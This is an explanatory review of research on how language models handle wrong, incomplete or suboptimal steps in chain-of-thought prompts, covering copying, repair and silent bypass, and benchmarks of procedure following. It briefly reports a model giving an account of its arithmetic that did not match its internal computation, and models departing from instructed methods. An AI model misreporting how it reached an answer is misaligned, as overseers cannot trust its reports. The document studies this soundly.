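# How language models respond to flawed steps in chain-of-thought prompts

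## What counts as a flawed procedure, and what a model can do with one

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It receives text, called the prompt, and continues it. Chain-of-thought prompting means writing the prompt so that the model sets out its reasoning steps in words before it gives a final answer. These steps are called a chain of thought, whether a person or the model writes them. People give models written procedures in several forms, from solved examples to half-finished solutions, and some contain mistakes or gaps. Researchers study what a model does with a flawed step and how its final answer changes.

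*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) introduced the technique of putting a few solved problems, each with its reasoning, in the prompt before a new question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. A conventional prompt gave only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt also included the steps: 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The next question was how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after the conventional prompt and 9, the correct answer, after the chain-of-thought prompt. With only eight such examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model achieved the highest accuracy recorded until then on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

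Wei and colleagues noted that in some of their simpler tasks, such as joining the last letters of two words, the examples already contained the whole solution, so the model only had to repeat the same steps with new symbols. A model that works this way would presumably repeat a bad step too. They also warned that chain-of-thought prompting offers "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths".

Later models depend less on the examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that strong recent models reason well on mathematics without examples, and that examples mainly set the format of the answer. So when a prompt today contains a flawed step, the model often already has a sound method it could use instead.

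### Where a procedure enters the prompt

A user who wants a model to add 58 and 67 by columns can put the method into the prompt in four places.

- A worked example is a different sum, say 46 + 38, solved step by step for the model to imitate.
- A stated rule describes the method in general terms: add the units, carry any ten into the next column, then add the tens.
- A workflow is an ordered list of steps for the task at hand. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, treat a workflow as a sequence of goals and leave the model to find its own way to each one.
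- Partial reasoning is the opening of a solution, such as "8 + 7 = 15, so write 5 and", which the model has to continue.

Partial reasoning differs from the rest in that the model continues the text as though it were its own work, which lets experimenters plant mistakes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), researchers took a chain of thought that a model had written, replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The same method works on reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), researchers put an unhelpful passage at the start of the model's thinking and left the thinking section open so that the model could recover.

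### Wrong, incomplete and suboptimal procedures

A wrong procedure has at least one step that leads to a wrong result when followed exactly. An incomplete procedure omits a step the task needs, so the model must supply it. A suboptimal procedure is slower than another or poorly suited to the task, though its steps may all be correct.

| Procedure | Steps for 58 + 67 | Result of exact execution |
|---|---|---|
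| Correct | 8 + 7 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 | 125 |
| Wrong | 8 + 7 = 15, write 5, discard the 1; 5 + 6 = 11 | 115 |
| Incomplete | Add each column and write down the total, with no instruction for totals above 9 | Undetermined |
| Suboptimal | Start at 58 and count up 67 times | 125 |

The incomplete method gives different answers depending on how the reader handles the missing carry. A very literal reader would write the two column totals side by side and get 1115. Someone who drops the extra digit gets 115, and someone who already knows how to carry gets 125. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) spelled out an addition algorithm in the prompt, aiming to remove ambiguities such as an implicit carry.

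Counting up is harder to fault because every step is true, but having many steps gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model had an independent 1% chance of miscounting at each step, it would get through 67 steps without error only about half the time (0.99 to the power 67 is 0.51). Wang and colleagues also point out that a prescribed workflow can constrain a model that would have found a better strategy unaided.

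### Two meanings of "faithful"

Papers on this subject use the word "faithful" for two properties that are easy to confuse. Faithful execution means carrying out the given steps exactly as written, whether or not they are right. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tests this in isolation by giving a model two numbers and a list of simple arithmetic steps, which it must execute to return the last value. By this standard, a model that receives the discard-the-carry rule and answers 115 is faithful.

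Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example very similar to 58 + 67. The company's researchers traced the internal computation of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but doesn't accurately describe what the model had computed.

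Either property can occur without the other. For example, a model given the correct column method could write out each step while parallel paths like those in Claude supply the digits. Its text would match the instructions but not reflect what produced the answer. A model given the discard rule could write that it will carry the 1 anyway, and then do so. It would have failed to execute the procedure, but its text may accurately record how it got the answer.

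*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness of the reasoning. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term more loosely in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, counting reasoning text as faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. This is practical because a reader can check it from the text alone, but it is a weaker property. Claude's story about carrying the 1 would probably count as faithful under this definition.

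### Copying, repair and silent bypass

Suppose the prompt contains the rule to discard the carry, followed by the question 58 + 67. One possible reply is:

> 8 + 7 = 15. Write 5 and discard the 1. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 115.

This is copying. The model carries the flaw forward and its answer is wrong as a result. Many papers call it error propagation. Another reply might be:

> 8 + 7 = 15. The rule is to discard the 1, but that 1 is a ten and belongs in the next column. 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. The answer is 125.

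Here the text identifies the bad step and corrects it, which is repair, or self-correction in many papers. The model could also reply:

> 8 + 7 = 15, so the last digit is 5. 5 + 6 + 1 = 12. The answer is 125.

This is silent bypass, in which the model reaches the right answer without using the flawed step or mentioning it. Answering only "125" would also be silent bypass. Repair is much more useful to the person who wrote the prompt, because a bypassed rule stays in the prompt with no sign that it is bad.

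Yee and colleagues drew the same line between recoveries that name the error and recoveries that do not. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used all three categories to sort more than 21,000 continuations of altered reasoning by a small open model, and classified about 28% as copying. Repair and bypass are the hardest categories to tell apart. For example, a reply might work out 115 by the rule, add "checking: 60 + 65 = 125", and settle on 125. It corrects the result without calling the rule wrong, so two careful readers might classify it differently. Jia and Mu, who used a language model as judge, found that the split between repair and bypass changed a great deal with the wording of the judge's instructions, while the count of copying remained stable.

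The categories fit the other kinds of flaw less neatly. With the incomplete method, a model can point out that the instructions do not cover a column total of 15, which is a repair, or it can carry the 1 without comment. With the suboptimal method, a model that counts to 125 has followed the flawed procedure completely and still answered correctly, so the only sign of the flaw is the length of the reply.

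### Why accuracy is weak evidence

Counting right and wrong answers does not distinguish most of these cases. Under the discard rule, a model may reach 125 through repair or bypass. A wrong answer may come from copying or from a mistake unrelated to the rule.

Wei and colleagues already saw both problems on a small scale. They read 50 solutions with correct answers by LaMDA 137B, another Google model, and found two that had reached the answer by coincidence through faulty reasoning. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% were correct except for a minor mistake, such as a calculation error or a missing step. Models also often make mistakes when the procedure is sound. In tests of sound procedures by Panda and colleagues, average accuracy on the first answer fell from 63% for 5-step procedures to 20% for 95-step ones.

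Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) showed a way around this in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, a study of schoolchildren whose addition seemed erratic. One pupil answered 1345 to 328 + 917, which is 100 too many. Brown and colleagues worked out that the pupil carried the 1 correctly but never cleared it, and so added it again in the next column. For two more sums, they could then predict the pupil's exact answers, 1361 and 700, which carelessness would be unlikely to produce. Similarly, a language model that follows the discard rule it was given should answer 115, and an answer of 124 would suggest something else had gone wrong.

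The problem has to trigger the flaw. The pupil who never cleared the carry would get 58 + 67 right, because there is no third column where the leftover 1 could be added. The discard rule also gives the right answer to 52 + 36, where no column adds up to more than 9. In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) turned 101 documented misconceptions in school mathematics into small programs, each of which computes the wrong answer that the misconception produces. They constrained the problems so that the misconception always affects the working. For instance, a subtraction problem meant to expose bad borrowing gets digits that force a borrow. Yee and colleagues checked by hand that each altered number would change the final answer if the model used it in later steps.

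Even an answer of 115 is not conclusive evidence that the model followed the flawed rule, because forgetting to carry is also a natural slip. Another pupil in the 1977 report wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit in each column, getting 11 for 87 + 93. The same procedure gives 11 for 58 + 67, which hardly anyone would reach by accident. With a less distinctive flaw, the experimenter needs to know how often the model gives the predicted answer without being taught the rule.

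That is one reason to run a no-guidance baseline, meaning the same questions with no procedure supplied. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gives another, under the name "question-solvability confound". It arises when

accuracy with the written reasoning − accuracy from the question alone ≤ ε,

where ε is some small margin. In that situation the model can answer from the question, and its robustness to a corrupted step is no evidence about whether it uses the written steps. By this standard 58 + 67 is a poor test of robustness for any current model, which can add the numbers unaided. The confound cuts only one way, though. If a model answers 115 with the discard rule and 125 without it, the rule clearly had an effect, however easy the sum.

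The remaining comparison is with a correct procedure of the same kind. Wang and colleagues include it in their benchmark, which tests the same model on the same task with no workflow, a good one, a bad one, one that stops partway, and one that starts well but becomes misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 80% with no guidance, 90% with a correct procedure and 60% with a wrong one. The two procedures differ by 30 points, but only 20 of those are harm relative to no guidance. The other 10 are the benefit the correct procedure would have added. The scores also don't show how the wrong procedure caused the harm. If most of the wrong answers are the ones that procedure would produce, and those answers are rare at baseline, the model is copying. If the wrong answers are scattered, the procedure may only have confused the model.

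A model that does not answer 115 may have noticed the mistake in the rule, or it may have failed to carry the rule out. When Chen and colleagues described a misconception to nine models and explicitly asked them to apply it, the models gave the predicted wrong answer only 32.3% of the time on average. The same models solved 65.7% of the problems correctly when asked for the right answer.

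## Whether models use the method they are told to use

Models skip and garble steps even when the procedure they are given is sound, and they sometimes replace it with their own method. Experimenters need to know how often this happens before they conclude much from a model departing from a flawed procedure.

### Executing a correct procedure

Each of the 55,000 problems in the arithmetic test by Panda and colleagues starts with two inputs, and every later step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. The researchers told the models to show each intermediate value and not to "reinterpret or optimize" the steps. They tested 15 openly available models, ranging from 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.1 trillion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B did best overall, with 60% of its first answers correct, and Mistral 7B did worst, with 1.5%.

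Average accuracy falls from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95 steps, much less than it would if errors at each step were independent. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps corresponds to about 91% per step, and at that rate only 0.02% of answers would be correct after 95 steps. Averaging over strong and weak models, and over easy and hard operations, probably explains part of the difference.

Accuracy was about 35 points higher on procedures made up only of additions or only of subtractions than on those made up only of multiplications or divisions. Some products were as large as 10^190, and a model could easily get one wrong while following every instruction, so the accuracy figures understate how often the models at least tried to execute the procedure. When steps could use values from up to seven steps earlier, average accuracy fell by another 24 points.

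Many responses contained no readable answer, and the share that did contain one fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures. Unfinished traces also became more common. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of responses with exactly the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points. Premature answers are harder to interpret. gpt-oss-120B often answered almost immediately without writing out the steps, but some other models wrote all the steps, answered, and then kept writing at great length, which makes the answer look early when it wasn't. Models almost never recovered from a wrong first answer. Accepting a correct answer anywhere in the response raised average accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points.

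In one of the sample problems, a correct final answer does not show whether the model followed the steps. With inputs 8 and 7, the steps are S3 = S1 + S2, S4 = S3 − S2, S5 = S4 − S2, S6 = S4 − S2 and S7 = S2 + S5. The additions and subtractions cancel, so this procedure always returns its first input, here 8. gpt-oss-120B printed only the answer, 8. It may have worked through the steps without printing them, or it may have noticed the cancellation and skipped them, against the instructions. Mistral 7B answered 12, listed every value correctly down to S7 = 8, and then gave 12 again.

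*L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by grading the steps themselves. It tested 20 models on small Python programs that used only simple operations, such as adding two numbers or removing the last item of a list. The model had to trace the program line by line, writing each variable's new value, and a single wrong line failed the whole trace. The prompt also contained four correct traces of the same program on other inputs as examples.

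Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with long reasoning switched on, got 95.1% of whole traces right, and GPT-4o got 76.4%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are dated, but the types of mistake are informative. GPT-4o completed an average of 112.5 out of about 126 steps before its first error, and often failed near the end by skipping steps. A typical omission was the last check of a loop's condition. This would not change what the program returns, so a test of final answers would have missed it. Copying errors are more harmful, and even the closed commercial models sometimes repeated or dropped items when they carried a list from one step to the next.

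Most of these slips seem to occur on programs the model is able to execute. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, produced a correct trace in 86.6% of single attempts, but with 31 attempts per program, it got at least one right for 99.8% of programs. Adding more correct traces to the prompt didn't reliably help. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on programs averaging 164 steps rose from 28% with 2 examples to 47% with 16, then fell to 40% with 32, although the prompt was still well within the length the model supports.

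### The dispute over puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) attributed failures of this kind to a limit in the models' reasoning. The study tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. Panda and colleagues recount that models could fail even when the prompt contained the full solution procedure. They also cite a follow-up by Varela and colleagues (2025), which found that performance varied substantially with the design of the task.

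Raju and Netrapalli (2026), replying in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, accept that accuracy collapses but dispute the explanation. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, with shuffled labels to rule out memorised solutions, and asked for the first c moves. The prompt included a rule that determines every move: when the move's number is written in binary, the position of the lowest 1 identifies the disk. Following this rule requires no planning, yet accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

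Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that determines which earlier text it draws on. Once the accumulated error crosses a threshold, the model writes a wrong symbol. Under some simplifying assumptions, the accuracy a on a task of length c is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. The parameter r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of wrong symbols that compete with the right one. The ratio is the probability that q random errors, each with a typical size proportional to c, have a combined size below the threshold.

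This curve stays close to 1 for a while and then drops. With the values that fit Gemini 2.5 Pro on the puzzle (r = 0.000075 and q = 3), the predicted accuracy is 99.9% for 50 moves, 74% for 100 and 20% for 200. So a constant noise rate can produce what looks like a sudden collapse. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because Raju and Netrapalli did not measure errors in attention directly, and a version in which the errors grow with the square root of c fits the data about equally well.

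Whichever explanation is right, models will get some answers wrong just because the procedure is long, so a flawed procedure should be compared with a correct one of the same length.

### When the model has a method of its own

A model that loses its place in a procedure is at least attempting it. On familiar tasks, a model may instead use a different method from the start.

When Raju and Netrapalli asked models to add two long numbers, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 followed their curve as the numbers grew, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was erratic and did not fit. They suspected that Pro was choosing different methods for different lengths, so they tested a prompt that specified the method without using the word "addition". It told the model to split each number into digits, reverse the two lists, pair them up, add each pair, carry the tens, reverse the result and join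 it into a number, writing out the result of every step. With this prompt, the accuracy of all three models fitted the curve.

This evidence is indirect, since nobody observed which methods Pro used with the plain prompt, but it is what one would expect if Pro had varied its method until the instructions fixed it. The forced method also seems to have helped the other two models. According to the fitted values, Flash's accuracy drops to roughly 60% at about 16 digits with the plain prompt and at about 24 digits with the forced method. DeepSeek R1's accuracy drops to that level at about 16 and 32 digits, respectively.

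In early runs with the two Gemini models, the sample answer in the plain prompt contained an unintended mistake. Accuracy was similar after Raju and Netrapalli corrected it, and they suggest that the models did not need the example because they had learned addition in training.

A model can also be much better at executing one correct method than another. For multiplication, the original prompt prescribed the schoolbook method of multiplying by one digit at a time and adding up the results. Another prompt had the model turn each number into a polynomial, labeling each digit with its place, and then multiply the polynomials. Flash was more accurate with the polynomial method than either it or the stronger Pro was with the original prompt. A method that looks roundabout to a person may suit a model better, so whether a method is suboptimal depends partly on who carries it out.

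Some tests specify a method and leave the model to work out the steps. For *AlgBench*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had competitive programmers write more than 3,000 problems, each designed for one of 27 algorithms, and told the model which algorithm to use. One problem asks for the number of ways to arrange eight students in rows for a photograph. The model is told to use linear dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from smaller versions of the problem, although direct counting would also work with only eight students.

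They put replacement of the requested algorithm in an error class of its own, with four types:

- The model tries every possibility instead of using the efficient method.
- It derives the answer from a formula and skips the algorithm.
- It declines to carry out the detailed steps.
- It guesses, or switches to an unrelated method without giving a reason.

The definition covers departures "regardless of the correctness of the alternative solution", but Sun and colleagues classified only responses whose final answer was wrong. A model that used a different algorithm and got the right answer counted as a success. The error counts therefore can't show how often models replace the requested method.

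In a related error, models often set up a correct solution and then dropped it to look for a better one, particularly on dynamic programming problems. In one example, the model defined the right quantities and began to fill in the starting values, then wrote that there might be a better solution and started over. Sun and colleagues link this to training that discourages highly predictable text, such as the brackets and numbers that fill a long table of values. Their evidence is that such text often appears near words like "wait", which doesn't establish that it causes the switch.

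### Methods that do not suit the question

In AlgBench, the requested method is the right one for the problem. *Compliance versus Sensibility* (Tan, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it isn't, using three general types of reasoning. Deduction applies a general rule to a case to reach a conclusion that is certain. Induction infers a rule from observations. Abduction looks for the hypothesis that best explains what happened.

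Each question called for one type of reasoning. Logic problems called for deduction, number sequences for induction, and stories with a missing middle for abduction. A fourth set, of factual claims to check against evidence, contained both deductive and abductive questions. The prompt told the model to act as a logician and use one of the three types, which might not suit the question. A second model, usually GPT-5.1, then labeled the type of reasoning in each response. This gives four possible outcomes.

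| Reasoning in the response | Average share of trials |
|---|---|
| Suits the question and follows the instruction | 32.2% |
| Suits the question but goes against the instruction | 43.5% |
| Follows the instruction but does not suit the question | 18.6% |
| Neither | 5.7% |

These averages include trials in which the instructed type suited the question. If each question ran once with each of the three instructions, as the design implies, these were a third of the trials. In the other two thirds, the models used the type that suited the question about 65% of the time and the instructed type about 28% of the time.

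The same adjustment changes how the scores of individual models look. A model that ignored the instructions and always chose the suitable type would still comply in a third of trials, by coincidence. Olmo 3 7B complied in 39%, barely more than that. Llama 3.1 8B complied most often, at 65%, and used the suitable type least often. GPT-5.1 used the suitable type in 88% of trials.

On the logic problems, models were generally more accurate when they disobeyed an unsuitable instruction. Gemini 3 Flash was right 87% of the time when it rejected such an instruction and 42% when it obeyed. But the model's own behaviour determined which responses fell into each group, and a confusing question might both change the model's usual method and lead to a wrong answer. Comparing all responses by the instruction they received avoids this problem and shows much smaller differences. Qwen3-32B solved 86% of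 the logic problems when told to use deduction, 83% with induction and 82% with abduction. The unsuitable instructions presumably did little damage because the model often ignored them.

The instructions reduced accuracy more for Olmo 3.1 32B on the story questions, where it scored 59% with the abductive instruction and 33% with the deductive one. Each question has two options, so guessing would give 50%, and a score of 33% suggests that the model often picked neither. It may have been following the deductive instruction, since neither option follows from the story with certainty.

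These results depend on labels from the judge, GPT-5.1, which agreed with human labels on 89% of 360 responses. That is good agreement for a hard task, but the 11% error rate is larger than the whole "neither" category, so the "neither" figure may be mostly noise. The judge may also mislabel responses that echo the instruction's wording. In one case, Tan and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to use abduction on the claim that Montana is home to the city of Missoula. The model wrote that it would look for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", repeating the instruction's wording, and then took the answer directly from a premise that listed Missoula among Montana's cities. The judge correctly labelled this as deduction, but it could miss a subtler imitation, which would overstate how often the models followed the instruction.

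Tan and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict in the models' confidence. They asked models whether their answer was true and measured the probability of "true". Among correct answers, average confidence was 0.71 when the model had complied and 0.69 when it hadn't. Among wrong answers, the averages were 0.57 and 0.48. Both differences are statistically significant but very small relative to the spread of the scores. The compliant group also includes the trials without a conflict, so the lower confidence in the other group may have little to do with disobedience.

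Their probes provide more evidence about why the models disobeyed. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from a model's internal activity. Probes could identify the instructed type of reasoning almost perfectly, even when the response went on to use another. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about the instruction, although a probe can't show whether the models used it. Whether the model would comply was harder to detect, and the signal was usually strongest in the middle and late layers.

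Tan and colleagues also tried to make a model use the prescribed method more often. They averaged the difference in internal activity between compliant and non-compliant responses and added it to four middle layers of Olmo 3 7B while it generated text, a technique called steering. This increased compliance by up to 29%. However, stronger steering reduced accuracy on story questions with the abductive instruction, apparently because the model followed the prescribed reasoning so closely that it failed to mark its final answer as required. Steering in the opposite direction improved accuracy with all three instructions.

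### Reasoning ability and obedience

In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the Qwen models used suitable reasoning more often, but followed instructions less often, when their long thinking was switched on. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* that there is a general tension between reasoning well and following instructions. Their MathIF benchmark adds one to three requirements to a mathematics problem, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese, and a program checks whether the response meets them. Qwen3-14B followed instructions best of the 23 reasoning models tested, but it met every requirement on only 51% of the problems.

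Several results provide evidence of a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions. Training a model to reason at length, whether by imitation or reinforcement learning, tended to make it follow instructions less well, and the effect increased with the length of its reasoning. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. Limiting the length made models follow instructions somewhat better but reduced their accuracy. Adding requirements to the math problems also lowered most models' accuracy. Qwen3-14B's fell from 71% to 64%.

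Across models, however, better reasoners are not always less obedient. The Qwen3 models were among the best at both obeying and solving, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B was poor at both, with 9% for obeying and 47% for solving. The way developers train models seems to matter more than how well the models reason.

Long reasoning can also help a model follow instructions when the instructions are a procedure to execute. When Sun, Hsieh and colleagues made QwQ-32B skip its thinking, the share of program traces it got right fell from 87% to 23%. Thinking does little to help with the requirements in MathIF, which concern the format, length and wording of a response. An instruction to use a particular method falls between these two kinds, and the effect of reasoning probably depends on whether the model already tends to use a different method.

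How well a model follows an instruction also depends on whether the instruction applies to its reasoning or its final output. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues gave 13 leading models problems with a restriction on how they could reason, such as thinking about genetics without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such restrictions 61.9% of the time in its final output but only 2.7% of the time in its reasoning. Control over the reasoning was better in larger models and worse on harder problems. It also declined with training. A small Olmo model's score fell by more than 90% during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

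These restrictions are about words and style, so the 2.7% is not an estimate of how often a model will reason by a prescribed method. But the gap suggests that reading only the final output may not be enough to tell whether a model followed a method or a deliberately misleading workflow.

The gap may also be narrower in later models. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 controlled its reasoning better than GPT-5, but they could not establish why. OpenAI says it will track this measure from GPT-5.4 onwards.

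## Invalid reasoning in worked examples

The language models of 2022 kept most of the benefit of worked examples even when the steps made no sense. This is surprising because a model has to infer from the examples how to solve the next problem, so bad reasoning in them might teach it to reason badly, or at least make them no more helpful than bare answers.

### The original experiment

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) started with eight worked examples for GSM8K and four for Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each combine several facts. They kept the statements that repeat the question and rewrote the other steps by hand so that they no longer led to the answer and contained little valid reasoning that could help with the problem.

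In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and together they eat 35. A valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version starts with the 10 more chocolates that the sister has than Leah, adds the 35 they ate to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

Most of the invalid examples still end with the right answer, but one of the eight arithmetic examples gives 37 instead of 33, and two of the four factual examples also give wrong answers. One of these is about how the founder of the fashion label Versus died. The reasoning goes from a Versus line that began in 2009 to Michael Jackson's death that year, and the answer is "intoxication", but the founder, Gianni Versace, was shot by a gunman.

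Wang and colleagues used 800 GSM8K problems to test PaLM, two OpenAI models, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with further training on instructions. For comparison, they also used examples that gave only the answers.

| Model | Answers only | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 76% |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 73% |
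| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 92% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 101% |

The last column is (invalid − answers only) / (valid − answers only). Wang and colleagues put the result more strongly, saying that invalid examples kept over 80–90% of the performance with valid ones. Their main model, text-davinci-002, did score 81% as high with invalid examples (39.5) as with valid ones (48.5), but both scores include points the model would have scored with bare answers. On Bamboogle, it similarly kept 76% of the gain, scoring 20.6 with answers only, 45.2 with valid reasoning and 39.4 with invalid reasoning.

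The models didn't imitate the bad logic. In the version published in 2023, Wang and colleagues show a model's solution to a problem about Julie, who reads 12 pages of a 120-page book one day and twice as many the next, then wants to read half of the remaining pages. After the invalid examples, the model correctly calculated that 84 pages remained and that half of them was 42. Almost all the correct answers came with valid steps like these, so they count as cases of silent bypass.

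Wang and colleagues' results suggest that text-davinci-002 did better with valid examples than with invalid ones, although they concluded that there was probably no systematic difference. Of the 800 problems, the model solved 134 only with valid examples and 62 only with invalid ones. If validity made no difference, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a million times. The types of mistake looked similar with both kinds of example, but that comparison covered only 40 solutions.

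### Relevance and order

To find out which features of the examples did matter, Wang and colleagues divided each solution into two parts. Bridging objects are the numbers and equations in arithmetic, or the people and places in factual questions, that a solution needs to reach the answer. Language templates are the words around them, such as "in total they had".

The numbers and the wording can each be irrelevant or incoherent. They are relevant if they draw on the question, and coherent if their steps come in a workable order. In the chocolate problem, irrelevant numbers would give Leah 19 chocolates and her sister 31. Irrelevant wording would keep the original numbers but use them to describe how long Patricia's hair needs to grow. Incoherent wording would describe the sisters eating chocolates before giving the number they started with.

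Wang and colleagues made each change to the valid examples, so these tests don't include the invalid logic. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 on GSM8K was as follows.

| Change to the valid examples | Numbers | Wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of order | 35.8% | 25.8% | 23.1% |
| Unrelated to the question | 27.5% | 32.8% | 11.0% |

All of these scores are lower than the 39.5% with invalid logic, and making both parts irrelevant was worse than giving no reasoning at all. The model did copy these flaws. The researchers read 20 solutions from the fully irrelevant condition, and 15 were about something other than the question, often stock subjects such as cats and dogs. When the wording of the examples was out of order, 14 of 20 solutions were also incoherent.

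One possible reason is that every irrelevant example is unrelated to its question in the same way, whereas the invalid steps contain different errors and so give the model no consistent rule to learn. However, the changes don't always rank in the same order. For PaLM on Bamboogle, putting the names out of order hurt performance much more than replacing them with unrelated ones, the reverse of the pattern for text-davinci-002.

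### Other tasks and smaller errors

Critics objected that the evidence came from a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* by testing BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks on which earlier models had done worse than the average person. They could afford to test only one model, OpenAI's Codex, with three examples per task. On average, examples with invalid reasoning worked almost as well as those with valid reasoning, and better than those that gave only answers. However, the results varied greatly between tasks, and no kind of prompt was best on all of them.

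Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the published "valid" examples for three of the tasks already contained errors. In one, −61 times −3 was given as 123. The researchers who wrote the examples confirmed the mistakes, which apparently went unnoticed because the examples worked anyway.

However, Schaeffer and colleagues exaggerate when they call the new examples "completely illogical". One includes the claim that English does not allow multiple negatives, so "not not True" means "not True". But it begins with a correct reminder of the order of operations and then simplifies the expression piece by piece, which is a useful way to lay out a solution.

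Smaller errors had already proved mostly harmless in arithmetic. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, put false statements such as 5 + 3 = 7 into the examples given to a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 27.4% to 24.4%, still well above the 10.1% it reached with examples that gave only the answers. False date calculations in the examples made almost no difference to its accuracy on questions about dates.

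The exception was a task that asked whether a sentence about sport was plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line". The worked examples named the player's sport and the activity's sport, and the answer was yes if they matched. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh gave the wrong sport for the activity, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, below the 71.1% for examples that gave only answers. They suggest that the error obscured what the task was. A problem is still recognizable as arithmetic when its worked solution contains a slip, but this task consisted entirely of comparing the two sports.

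In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that the length of the reasoning matters more than its accuracy. They lengthened examples without adding information, for instance by restating the question or checking the answer. This raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.8% to 78.8% with model-generated examples. They then put one error in each example and found that this did little harm on arithmetic but more on logic problems, such as tracking whether a coin is heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone.

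The arithmetic errors were very mild. One example contains the false sum 10 + 8 = 48, immediately followed by the correct one, 10 + 38 = 48. A model's robustness to such a slip doesn't show that it would be robust to a long chain of wrong steps.

Jin and colleagues ran a harsher test, changing the numbers so that the example's reasoning no longer matched its question. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy with handwritten examples fell only from 64.7% to 62.1%. In another study, text-davinci-002's accuracy had fallen 21 points with irrelevant numbers. This is only a rough sign that the newer model was more robust, because the two studies changed the numbers in different ways.

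### Wrong explanations beside right ones

Invalid reasoning can also be useful if the prompt labels it as wrong. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo four examples, each with a correct explanation followed by one labelled "wrong explanation". They produced the wrong explanations automatically by shuffling the numbers and names in the correct ones. Compared with ordinary worked examples, these prompts raised accuracy from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle.

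The model probably wasn't learning which mistakes to avoid. In a preliminary trial, its accuracy on GSM8K was higher with wrong explanations about an unrelated subject, like Patricia's hair (80.2%), than with ones that contained logical mistakes (76.0%). A model wouldn't need a warning against such unrelated explanations. The ordinary examples were also a weak comparison on some tasks. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, accuracy was 67.2% with them and 69.3% with bare answers. Chia and colleagues did not test wrong explanations on their own, so their results don't show how a model would respond to an unlabelled flaw.

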